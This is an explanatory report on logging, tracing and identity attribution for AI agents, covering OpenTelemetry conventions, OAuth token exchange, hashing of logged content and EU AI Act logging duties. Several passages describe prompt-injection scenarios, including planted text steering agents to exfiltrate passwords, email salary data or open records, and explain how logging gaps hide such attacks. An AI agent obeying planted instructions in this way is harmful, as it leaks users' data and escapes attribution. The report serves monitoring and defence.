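# Telemetry and monitoring for AI systems: recording which resources are used, which systems are accessed, and by whom

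## What AI telemetry records and who uses it

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about its own activity. Engineers have long used it to find out why a website is slow or which server has failed, and security teams use much the same data to track intruders. AI telemetry records what a model received and produced, what the surrounding software then did, what that cost, and under whose authority it happened. It matters to organisations because many now run AI assistants that read files, query databases and send messages, often with an employee's access rights.

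### Agents, tool calls and an example

An AI model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop and connects to other software, so that the model's output can trigger actions. The program sends the model an instruction and a list of tools, and the model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. The program carries out any request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Each round trip to the model is a model call, and each request to a program, file, database or outside service is a tool call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries co-wrote, adds that agents work towards loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention, and that some create sub-agents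 for parts of a task.

Suppose Dana, who works in a company's accounts department, asks an agent to chase overdue invoices. The first model call returns a request for a list of unpaid invoices, which the program passes to the finance system. The list shows that two customers owe money. The second model call includes that list and produces three requests: one for each customer's contact record in the customer database, and one for the larger debtor's payment history in the finance system. The third produces two reminders, which the program sends through Dana's email account. The fourth produces a short summary for Dana. In total, there are four model calls and six tool calls, two each to the finance system, the customer database and email. Dana may see only her request and the summary.

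### Logs, metrics, traces and where they go

A log is a record of events, with one entry for each. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence in a computing asset. When the agent fetches the list of invoices, the finance system might write an entry with the time, a user name, the action and the part of the system involved.

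A metric is a measurement that software takes while it runs, such as the number of tool calls in an hour or the average delay before a reply. The most familiar metric for AI is the number of tokens, the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that AI companies count to measure and bill for the use of their models. Metrics are mostly totals and averages, so they take little storage but are of little help in understanding a single request.

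A trace fills that gap. OpenTelemetry's *Signals*, from the project behind a widely used open standard for telemetry, defines a trace as the path of a request through an application. It consists of spans, each a timed step with a name, a start, a finish and a list of details. According to OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, each trace has an identifier of 16 random bytes and each span has one of 8 bytes. When one program calls another, it sends both identifiers, and the second program stores the caller's span identifier as the "parent" of its own span. Software can then assemble spans that arrived separately into a tree. Arize, which sells monitoring for AI applications, gives each model call and each tool call its own span, so Dana's request would produce eleven spans, one for the whole request and ten beneath it. The tree stops at any system that doesn't process the identifiers. If the email system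 doesn't, the trace records the agent's attempt to send a message but not what the email system did next.

Programs usually send their telemetry to a collector, a server that passes the data on to the tools where people read it. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes the collector as a set of pipelines in which receivers take data in, optional processors change it, and exporters send it on. A processor can add details or strip out personal information. It can also sample, keeping some traces and discarding the rest. An engineer can still estimate the typical delay from sampled data, but can't rely on it to prove what happened in a particular request.

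An audit log is kept as proof. NIST's glossary defines it both as "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events" and as a chronological record of accesses and operations. An audit log may look exactly like any other log, but somebody intends to rely on it later, so a missing entry or a wrong name does more damage.

Security teams bring many of these records together in a SIEM (security information and event management) system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that a SIEM gathers logs from across a network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity, and applies rules that raise alerts. For example, a rule might raise an alert when an account reads far more customer records than usual. A SIEM can only analyse the logs it receives. In the paper's example, an organisation forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory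 servers, which manage accounts and log-ins, and so has a blind spot for activity on the other two.

### Three questions

People who consult the records of an AI system mostly want to know which resources it used, which systems it accessed, and by whom.

"Resources" covers both what the agent consumed and what it read. Dana's request consumed tokens and computing time, which cost money. The program normally resends the whole conversation with every model call, so the input grows each time. A one-line instruction might lead to 1,000 input tokens in the first call, then 2,500, 4,000 and 4,500, for a total of 12,000. The agent also read a list of invoices, two contact records and a payment history. A finance director may care only about what the agent consumed, and a privacy officer only about what it read.

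The systems accessed were the three business systems and the model service, which often belongs to another company. There may be others, because a tool can call services of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside the monitoring boundary of the agent that uses them.

"By whom" is the hardest of the three to answer, because both the user and the model are correct answers. Dana asked only for reminders, and the model's output led to the opening of a payment history. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, adds that knowing the model's name helps very little here, and that a security team needs to know who owns the agent, who approved it and which identity it uses.

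### What each system keeps, and why the agent's name is missing

The table illustrates the records that Dana's request might leave under default settings, which differ between products. Scarfone and Souppaya note that an upgrade, a patch or a change of settings can alter what a machine logs, and that some organisations have to buy a better software licence to get the entries they want.

| System | What the agent did | Likely default record | Identity in the record |
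|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | 4 model calls | 4 usage records with time, model and token counts | The account or key of the agent program |
| Finance system | Listed unpaid invoices; opened a payment history | 2 access entries with time, action and record number | Dana |
| Customer database | Read 2 contact records | 1 log-in entry; 2 read entries only if an administrator has switched them on | Dana |
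| Email | Sent 2 reminders | 2 message entries with time, sender and recipient | Dana |
| Agent program | Ran the whole task | Anything from a full trace to nothing, depending on its developer | Varies |

Dana's name appears in the business systems because the agent program uses her sign-in. When she signs in, the company's identity system issues a token, a piece of signed data that other systems accept as proof of who she is (unrelated to the tokens of text above). The agent program attaches this token to its own requests. The finance system confirms that the signature is valid and that Dana has the necessary permissions, then writes her user name in the log. Every step works as designed. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog on software engineering, describes the same sequence in a case where the log credits a developer with merging a change to a program's code. The change was actually made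 by an agent she had launched four hours earlier, which acted on a planted message she had never read while she was at lunch.

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises against having agents reuse human credentials, saying that this makes agent and human actions indistinguishable in audit logs. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* makes the same point. Both companies sell products in this area, and neither passage includes a measurement. The argument hardly needs one, though, because a log cannot record an identity that was not in the request.

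An investigator can pick out the agent's work from the times only if Dana wasn't using the finance system herself at the same time. Suppose the agent lists the invoices at 10:02:14, Dana opens an invoice at 10:02:31, and the agent opens the payment history at 10:02:38. The finance log then holds three entries under one name within 24 seconds, and nothing in them shows which one Dana made.

If the agent instead uses a general-purpose service account, meaning an account for software rather than for a person, Dana's name no longer appears in the business systems. AWS points out that if several agents share the account, it also becomes harder to tell which of them acted. Both arrangements seem to be common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report, found that 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents, 31% let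 agents operate under human identities, and 52% used separate identities for software, with some overlap between the answers. It also found that 68% could not clearly distinguish human from agent activity. The organisations reported on themselves, and the report's sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for software, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

The usual remedy is a delegation record that carries both names, but how best to produce one is still under discussion. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation. The project was still taking comments in November 2026.

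### How this differs from ordinary software

A company could chase unpaid invoices without AI by using a script that looks them up every Monday, fetches the addresses and sends a standard letter. An administrator would give the script its own account. Its logs could record very little and still be enough, because anyone who wanted to know what the script did between two entries could read its code.

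The agent has no such code. Its program contains the loop and the list of tools, but the model determined the order of the steps and which records to open while the task was running. The run might have ended after two model calls if the finance system had returned no unpaid invoices, or needed a hundred tool calls if it had returned forty debtors. An investigator can't rely on running the request again to see what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because models have an element of chance and the surrounding text and data change. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* describes an AI system's execution as a distribution over possible behaviours, with no single path to reproduce. A step that wasn't recorded at the time may therefore be impossible to recover.

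One request also spreads over many systems. Websites have worked this way for years, and engineers developed distributed tracing to cope with it. Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how agents differ from microservices, the small cooperating programs that make up many modern applications. One difference is probably ownership, since a company that builds its own microservices can make every one of them pass on the trace identifier. Dana's agent crossed a finance product, a database, an email service and a model service that may come from four different suppliers, and the agent's developer controls none of them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a possible consequence, in which several agents jointly approve a payment or update a record, the result is wrong, and the fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent caused the error.

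Many scripts already run under the account of whoever wrote them, but such a script does the same few things each time. An agent with a user's token can do anything that user can do, in an order nobody chose beforehand.

### Who uses the records

Scarfone and Souppaya list the people in an organisation who handle or rely on logs, including security administrators, operations staff, incident response teams, auditors and compliance officers. These groups want different and sometimes conflicting things from the same data.

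Operations staff want to know whether the agent is working, how fast it runs, and how much it costs. Metrics and a sample of traces are generally enough for this. Microsoft cautions that uptime and error rates are poor guides to the quality of an AI system. For example, an agent can email a reminder to the wrong customer without causing an error in the email system.

Security analysts want alerts while there is still time to act, but the Australian Signals Directorate observes that security teams tend to collect too much data, and the resulting flood of false alarms leads them to miss real ones. AI agents that use people's accounts also make it harder to set a baseline for normal activity. If an agent starts reading records at machine speed through Dana's account, the SIEM will either raise alerts all day or need a more tolerant setting, which would also help a thief with Dana's password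 avoid detection.

Auditors and compliance officers seldom need records quickly, but they need complete records kept for a long time, because they need evidence that a rule held over a whole period. The Directorate advises against using a SIEM to store these records and recommends cheaper bulk storage for logs that don't help detect attacks.

Incident investigators need a complete record, in the right order, of a few minutes of activity. Goli asks for one linked record of the task, the tool calls, the authorisation decisions, the data accessed, any messages between agents and the final actions. Investigators also need the model's input and output text to find out why the agent opened a payment history, or whether text planted in a customer record steered it.

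Keeping those words makes logs larger and more sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents' logs grow large and repetitive, and Scarfone and Souppaya tell planners to check whether a log might capture personal information or passwords, even by accident. Because each model call resends the conversation so far, a full log of Dana's request would hold the list of invoices three times and both customers' contact details at least twice. Some organisations accept this and keep nearly everything for a short time. Goli would instead base the amount of logging on what the agent can do, recording much less for one that summarises public documents than for one that can move money or send messages to outsiders.

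## What a record of AI activity should contain

In one of the six tool calls for Dana's request, at 10:02:38, the agent opened the larger debtor's payment history, which she had not asked it to do. If the customer complains a month later, an investigator will find only a time, an action, a record number and Dana's name in the finance system's log. These details show little more than that somebody or something used her access.

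### One tool call, field by field

The table shows a fuller record of the same call, with fictional values. The last column gives a question the investigator could not answer without that field.

| Field | Value for this call | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:38.412 UTC | Did the agent open the history before or after it wrote the reminders? |
| Session identifier | sess-20881 | What else did the agent do in the same conversation? |
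| Request identifiers | Trace 7c1e; tool call 4, which model call 2 requested | Which model output led to this step? |
| Person | Dana | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Agent | invoice-assistant, version 2.3 | Which program does somebody need to fix or switch off? |
| Model version | The name requested and the dated version that answered | Did the behaviour start with a model update? |
| Tool | get_payment_history | Did the agent read something or change it? |
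| Resource | Payment history of customer 4471 | Whose data did the agent see? |
| Permission used | finance.read, from Dana's role, valid until 10:30 | Did the agent have the right to do this, and did it need so broad a right? |
| Approval decision | Allowed under rule "finance reads", version 4; no human approval | Did a person agree to this step, or did a rule let it through? |
| Result | Success; 38 payments, 6 kilobytes | Did any data come back? |
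| Tokens | 2,500 in and 150 out, for model call 2 | Why did the request use so much? |
| Cost | About 1 cent | Which request or department ran up the bill? |

Timestamps show the order of the steps only if the systems' clocks agree. If the email system's clock is a minute slow, its log will show the reminders being sent before the agent looked up the addresses. Shared identifiers avoid this problem. Auth0 recommends giving each agent run one stable identifier and including it in the identity system's logs, the agent's records and the agent's calls to outside services.

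*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, describes a scenario in which a theft is missed because the log doesn't link related entries. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise some bug reports, one of which contains hidden instructions. The agent reads a file of cloud passwords on the developer's machine and sends the contents to an outside address. The log has an entry for the file read and another for the web request. Each looks ordinary on its own, so the theft goes unnoticed for days and is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Dana's case is similar. Reading a payment history and sending an email can both be proper tasks for an accounts assistant, so the investigator needs to know whether anything from the payment history ended up in the email.

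The model has its own row because a supplier can change it while the agent program stays the same. Programs often request a model by a general name, and the supplier decides which version handles the request. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, from the database company Greptime, gives an example in which a version dated 6 August 2024 handles a request for "gpt-4o". If a log recorded only the requested name, an investigator could not tell from it that a change in behaviour coincided with a change of version.

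Permission is what Dana's role allows in general, and approval is the decision on this particular call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request for the user's salary details. The agent proposes to read the salary from the personnel system and then email an outsider. A checking program refuses both actions because the user delegated only the reading of a calendar. If the log held only completed calls, it would contain one harmless calendar read and no sign of the attack. A useful record therefore includes each refusal and the rule that produced it.

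When a person has to approve a step, the record should also show how the request ended. Auth0 describes a method in which the agent asks for permission and the user gets a prompt on their phone. The log then shows the request as started, pending, and finally approved, denied or expired. This lets an investigator distinguish a request the user saw and rejected from one they may never have seen.

A tool call has no token count of its own, because tokens belong to model calls, but it still adds to the cost of a run. The model call that requested it costs money, and its result lengthens the input of every later model call. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, the 12,000 input tokens of Dana's run cost 3.6 cents. The record should keep token counts as well as the cost, preferably by type, because nobody could check the bill from a single total. Greptime notes that suppliers usually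 charge less for cached input (text they have recently processed), while models that reason at length before answering add a further charge.

### The sample entry in "Clawed and Dangerous"

Chen and colleagues go further than most by printing a complete sample entry for one tool call, in which an agent reads a settings file to find out which testing software a project uses. Some of its fields match the table above: a time, a session, a user, a model, the agent platform's version, the tool, the policy rule and its version, and an outcome. The outcome section records a success code, a duration of 12 milliseconds, an output size of 1,847 bytes and a note that the call had no side effects.

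The entry also has information that the invoice record lacks. It includes the step of the agent's plan that the call belonged to, with a one-line description, and the number of times the plan has changed since the user approved it. It also shows where the inputs came from, how far to trust them, and which later step will use the output. With these fields, an investigator could search for every call in a session that used a particular permission after a particular change of plan. In Dana's case, a change count of 1 beside the payment history would show that the agent added this step after it had started work.

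Some of these fields are much harder to fill than others. Any program can log a tool's name, but trust labels require software that tracks each piece of text from where it entered to where it was used. The model probably writes the description of the plan step. If so, the description is evidence of what the model produced, but only weak evidence of why. The entry has no field for tokens or cost. It also allows only one user and one agent, so it could not represent an agent that passes work to another.

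Chen and colleagues call the entry illustrative and say nobody has validated it in production. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, arrive at a similar list: the original instruction, the authorisation and its limits, the tool's inputs (with sensitive parts removed) and outputs, the chain of delegation at the time of the call, the policy decision, and links to earlier steps. They say the links take the most resources to store and search. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both lists come from reasoning about what could go wrong. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined tests whether an audit record is complete, so there is little experimental evidence on which fields investigators could do without.

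### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If developers give the same field different names, such as "model", "model_name" and "engine", a SIEM cannot search across their products until somebody writes a translation for each. To avoid this, OpenTelemetry defines semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers spans for models and agents, metrics, and events that hold inputs and outputs, with extra rules for particular suppliers.

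Under these conventions, Dana's request would produce a trace roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent invoice-assistant
├── chat (model call 1)
├── execute_tool list_unpaid_invoices
├── chat (model call 2)
├── execute_tool get_contact
├── execute_tool get_contact
├── execute_tool get_payment_history
├── chat (model call 3)
├── execute_tool send_email
├── execute_tool send_email
└── chat (model call 4)
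```

The top-level entry is the agent run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation the run belongs to, and any data source it uses. It has a separate span, create_agent, for setting up an agent on a remote service.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the other two types. A model-call span must record the kind of operation and the supplier. It should normally also record the model requested, the model that answered, the reason the model stopped, and the numbers of input and output tokens, including how many input tokens came from a cache. An execute_tool span records the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and an error type if the call failed. The tool's arguments and result are optional, as are the model's input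 and output text. OpenTelemetry tells developers to leave all of this out by default and let users switch it on.

So the default record of the disputed call would show that invoice-assistant ran get_payment_history at 10:02:38 without an error. It would not identify customer 4471, because the customer number is one of the arguments. The tool span also has no standard field for the person, the permission, the approval decision or the cost. Developers can add their own fields, but then the translation problem returns for the fields that a security investigator needs most. The standard fields suit the engineers who keep AI applications running, and they rarely need to know who authorised a call.

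The default record also doesn't directly link a tool call to the model output that requested it. In the trace above, the tool calls sit beside the model calls, under the agent run. The identifier that links them appears in both the tool span and the text of the model's output, but with text capture off, only the tool span has it. An investigator can still infer the connection from the order of events when one agent works through its steps in turn, as Dana's did. If several agents are working at once under one request, the order may not be enough.

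#### Tools behind the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent program contains an MCP client, which sends requests in a standard format to an MCP server, and the server operates the tool. By default, the agent and the MCP server produce separate traces with nothing to link them. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP to fix this. As Greptime describes them, the client passes the trace identifiers to the server, so the server's span joins the agent's trace. The client's span records the MCP method, session, protocol version, request number and tool name. If other software in the agent program has already created an execute_tool span for the same call, the MCP software adds its details to that span, so the call does not appear twice.

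For Dana's request, this extends the record one step beyond the agent program, to the server in front of the finance system, but only if both the agent program and the server implement it. None of the fields in Greptime's example identifies a person, and the finance system may still keep its own log without a trace identifier.

#### Current status

The conventions are not finished. OpenTelemetry set up a working group for them in April 2024, and every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the AI part. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the supplier from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name" and replaced the method of recording conversations. Version 1.39 added MCP, and version 1.41 added a span for fixed workflows. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository so that they could develop at their own pace. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page,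 directs readers there. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the AI gateway company TrueFoundry, reports that as of 21 August 2026 the conventions in the new repository were still labelled "Development" and had no official release.

These changes matter to a security team because old and new names can be in use at the same time. OpenTelemetry asks developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old fields unless the user opts in to the new ones. An alert rule that looks for "gen_ai.provider.name" will then find nothing in records from an older program and won't report an error. Wang recommends adopting the conventions while keeping track of versions, and Greptime also considers them a reasonable bet because the core concepts have settled. Both companies sell products that use the conventions, but the advice seems sound because the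 alternative, private field names, would need translating anyway.

### Whose name goes in the log

Standard field names do not help if an identity never reaches the system that writes the log, so what an investigator finds depends on how the agent signs in. Here is the same call under three arrangements:

| How the agent signs in | Line in the finance system's log |
|---|---|
| Shared service account | `10:02:38 user=svc-ai read payments/4471 ok` |
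| Dana's own token | `10:02:38 user=dana read payments/4471 ok` |
| Delegated token | `10:02:38 user=dana actor=invoice-assistant read payments/4471 ok` |

A shared service account is simple to run and keeps AI activity separate from human activity, so anyone can search for everything that svc-ai did. But if ten agents use the account on behalf of 300 employees, the log line could refer to any of 3,000 combinations of agent and person. The finance system also can't apply Dana's own restrictions, so the account needs enough access for everybody's requests. Giving each agent its own account identifies the agent, but still not the person. Surapani and colleagues found this pattern in the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, where every call can be traced to the role the agent runs under but not to the person it acts for.

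If the agent uses Dana's own token, the finance system applies her limits correctly but logs the agent's work as hers. Auth0 sells a partial remedy, a central store from which agents fetch a user's token whenever they need it. The store logs each retrieval, so an investigator can check whether the agent fetched Dana's token shortly before 10:02:38. Auth0 concedes that this does not fully solve the problem. If Dana was also working in the finance system at that moment, the retrieval shows only that the agent could have made the request, and somebody still has to match the retrieval to a particular line in the finance system's log.

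The third arrangement uses OAuth, the family of standards behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. One of them, RFC 8693, defines a procedure called token exchange. Before it contacts the finance system, the agent program sends two tokens to the company's identity system: Dana's, and one that proves the agent's own identity. It also states which system it wants to reach and which permission it needs. The identity system checks whether this agent may act for Dana in this way. If so, it issues a new token, which contains roughly the following:

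```
sub:   dana
act:   { sub: invoice-assistant }
aud:   finance-system
scope: finance.read
exp:   10:30
```

Each line is a claim, a statement that the identity system has signed. "Sub" (subject) identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies the party using that authority. The other lines give the intended recipient, the permission and the expiry time. The finance system can now check and log both identities.

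This is the best of the three for an investigator, since the log line contains everything the other two do and identifies the person and the agent separately. The difficulty is getting every party to support it. A finance product whose developers never wrote code to read the actor claim will accept the token and log only "dana". The standard also allows exchanges in which the new token contains only the person, and the log would then omit the agent again. Many runs of the same agent can share one name, so the log still needs a session identifier.

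Surapani and colleagues examined current designs using specifications and official documentation. RFC 8693 is a published standard, unlike most documents in this area. They found that in a typical set-up with an MCP server and OAuth, the client and the server each prove their identity, but the token does not identify the person behind the request. They did not audit any live deployments, so individual companies may well do better.

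### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose invoice-assistant asks a second agent, credit-checker, whether the customer is likely to pay, and credit-checker opens the payment history. If both agents use the shared account, the log line does not change. If invoice-assistant passes Dana's token to credit-checker, the line still shows "dana", but either agent could have produced it.

With token exchange, credit-checker asks for a token of its own, and the identity system places one actor inside another:

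```
sub: dana
act: { sub: credit-checker, act: { sub: invoice-assistant } }
```

The finance system could then write `user=dana actor=credit-checker via=invoice-assistant`. The outer actor, `credit-checker`, is making the request, and the inner one, `invoice-assistant`, handed it the work. Under RFC 8693, systems consider only the person and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request, and earlier actors are included only as information. The chain is useful to an investigator, but the finance system should not use it to refuse requests that have passed through an untrusted agent.

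The new token ought to carry less authority than the old one. If credit-checker needs one payment history, it should not receive permission to read the whole finance system. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, with a limit of $1,500. One agent delegates to another, which finds a ticket for $847 and charges the user's card. They found no standard way to express the narrowing from "book the cheapest flight" to "charge exactly $847" so that the payment service could check it. The log can therefore show that an agent in the user's chain made the charge, but not that the charge matched the request. The MCP authorisation rules of July 2026 don't solve this, because they cover only the step from client to server and not longer chains.

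The problem gets worse when credit-checker belongs to another company. The two companies then share no identity system or log, and each can verify only the party it deals with directly. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry a valid identity at every step but can't be traced to a task a person authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls with no identity, because the calls pass every formal check. That seems right for detection, since an unidentified call would at least raise an alert.

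One proposed remedy is for agents to sign the chain of delegation. In the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, described by Surapani and colleagues, the system records the person's authorisation at the start of a session, and each agent adds a signed entry when it passes work on. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session identifier can check the chain later without contacting any of the companies. But all the agents have to take part, which is difficult to arrange among products from different suppliers. A more comprehensive proposal for agent identity, covering both delegation and audit, was still an individual's draft in July 2026, and no working group of the internet standards body had adopted it.

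Even a perfect chain would only partly answer the customer's complaint. A signature proves that the holder of a key delegated some authority, but not that Dana understood or wanted what followed. She approved "chase overdue invoices", a model turned that into a series of steps, and no signature covers the model's part. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't solve this, and that the practical answer is to ask a person before consequential actions. The approval record then matters as much as the identity fields. It should show what the person saw on the screen, because a record that Dana clicked yes means little if the prompt didn't mention a payment history.

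### Full text or hashes

The remaining choice is how to record the content of Dana's instruction, the model's output and the customer's payment history. An organisation can record the full text, or identifiers and a hash, which is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. The only practical way to recover the data from its hash is to guess the original.

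Logging hashes of what an agent reads, rather than the full text, limits how much confidential data the log exposes. In the finance system, only certain staff can open payment histories. If the log keeps a copy of each history the agent reads, anyone who can search the log or break into it can read them too. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log becomes a high-value target for this reason. Many investigations don't need the text. The identifiers already show that invoice-assistant opened customer 4471's history for Dana, and the finance system still has the history. If there is a dispute about which document the agent saw, the investigator can hash the company's copy and compare it with the logged hash. Chen and colleagues argue that hashing inputs and outputs preserves the ability to audit while limiting how much personal data the log collects. Privacy law is another reason to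 log less personal data.

The case for keeping full text is that a hash can be used to check a suspected text but not to recover an unknown one. Suppose a stranger planted an instruction in a customer's contact record, telling AI systems to look up payment histories, and removed it the next day. The log would have only a hash of the record as the agent read it, and the finance and customer systems would have only the cleaned version. An investigator could compare hashes and see that the record had changed, but would have no way to find out what had changed. Running the request again wouldn't help, because the planted text is gone. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, makes a related point about ordinary faults. Engineers can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data, but they usually have to read the prompt and reply to debug a bad answer from a model.

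Hashes also protect less than they seem to. If customer numbers have four digits, a laptop can hash all 10,000 possibilities in well under a second and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, provided the key stays out of the log. Hashes are also hard to compare because they match only when the content is identical, so if the finance system prints the current time at the top of each history, no two copies will match. Chen and colleagues don't strictly follow their own advice in their sample entry, which shows the file's location in plain text beside the hash. That was probably sensible, because an investigator who sees only a hash can't tell a harmless settings file from a file of passwords.

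For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text of prompts and responses in a separate store with its own access rules, and recording only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then search the traces freely, but investigators need permission to open the text. The conventions also suggest sending text to the store whether or not the system keeps the trace, so that sampling doesn't destroy evidence. If the trace also holds a hash of the text, investigators can use it to check whether a copy that turns up after the organisation has deleted the original is genuine.

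This arrangement looks better than either pure option, but somebody still has to decide how long to keep the text and who may read it, and a reference to deleted text is no better than a hash. The standard is also incomplete here. OpenTelemetry's text from before the move in June still had a note to define a common format for the references, so a SIEM could not rely on following them across products.

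Surapani and colleagues suggest varying the detail with the risk, keeping a full history for dangerous actions and a summary for the rest. But an attack often begins with a step that looks harmless. In the calendar example, the planted text arrived when the agent did a routine read of an invitation, and only the later steps looked dangerous. An organisation that kept text only for high-risk actions would have a record of the attempted email but not of the invitation that caused it. It would probably do better to keep, at least for a short time, whatever the agent read from sources that outsiders can write to, such as incoming email, web pages and customer records, and to use hashes and identifiers for material it can reliably retrieve from its own systems.

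## What laws, sector rules and official guidance require

Some laws set a minimum for what Dana's company must record, and others limit what it may keep. Most are older than AI agents and don't mention tool calls, so lawyers must work out whether an agent opening a payment history counts as an "event", an "activity" or a "business record". The answer depends mostly on the industry and what the agent is for.

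### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 general law on AI, requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring, exam marking and judging a person's creditworthiness (Annex III).

Chasing invoices isn't on the list, so invoice-assistant is probably not high-risk. Its helper, credit-checker, might be high-risk if the customer is a person rather than a company. In May, the European Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the draft would require companies to assess a multi-agent system from end to end, and they couldn't avoid the high-risk class by splitting it into modules. The logging duties could then apply to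 both invoice-assistant and credit-checker if the first routinely calls the second.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Article 12 concerns how the provider builds the system. As the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* sets out, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to at least one of these purposes:

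- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed so much that its original assessment no longer holds
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12 lists required log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the article doesn't require logs to name a user, tool or permission. It covers a tool call only if the call is relevant to one of the three purposes. It probably covers credit-checker opening a payment history, because credit-checker bases its judgement of the customer on that history.

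Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs. Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. The logs should therefore still exist if a customer complains after a month, but may have been lawfully deleted after a year.

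Both duties apply only to logs that the party controls. If credit-checker runs on its supplier's servers and the supplier shows customers only a result, the supplier must keep the logs and Dana's company may have none to keep. If each holds half of the record, each must keep its half. Neither article requires a shared identifier that would let someone join the halves later.

These texts are good evidence of what a company is required to do, but they don't show whether any company complies. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. This is a practitioner's impression with no count behind it, though it seems plausible given that the duty isn't yet in force.

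A log that satisfies the text may also be of little use. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual entries (inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors) are not enough to comply when people and AI share the work. It argues that many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was responsible for what, or because someone who was supposed to check the output didn't. A complete list of tool calls would not show either. The practical point is good, but the legal conclusion goes further than the wording of Article 12, which leaves the choice of events largely to the provider. A regulator could still adopt the stricter reading.

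#### The new dates

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The lawmakers cite, among other reasons, delays in writing the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that assess and supervise AI systems. They also removed machinery from the main regime, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including logging, to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

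Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. This test is hard to apply to agents, because a supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which roughly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A supplier could argue that it had planned to update the model, and nobody yet knows whether regulators would accept that.

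### Two unfinished logging standards

Two unfinished technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard written specifically for the AI Act. Members of the international bodies had until 10 February 2026 to vote on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970. It had reached the final-draft stage by June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*), and DIN, the German standards body, also lists it as a final draft on its project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft of prEN 18229-1 went out for comment on 28 May 2026. According to their catalogue entries, the European editions are due to be published on 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970 and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1.

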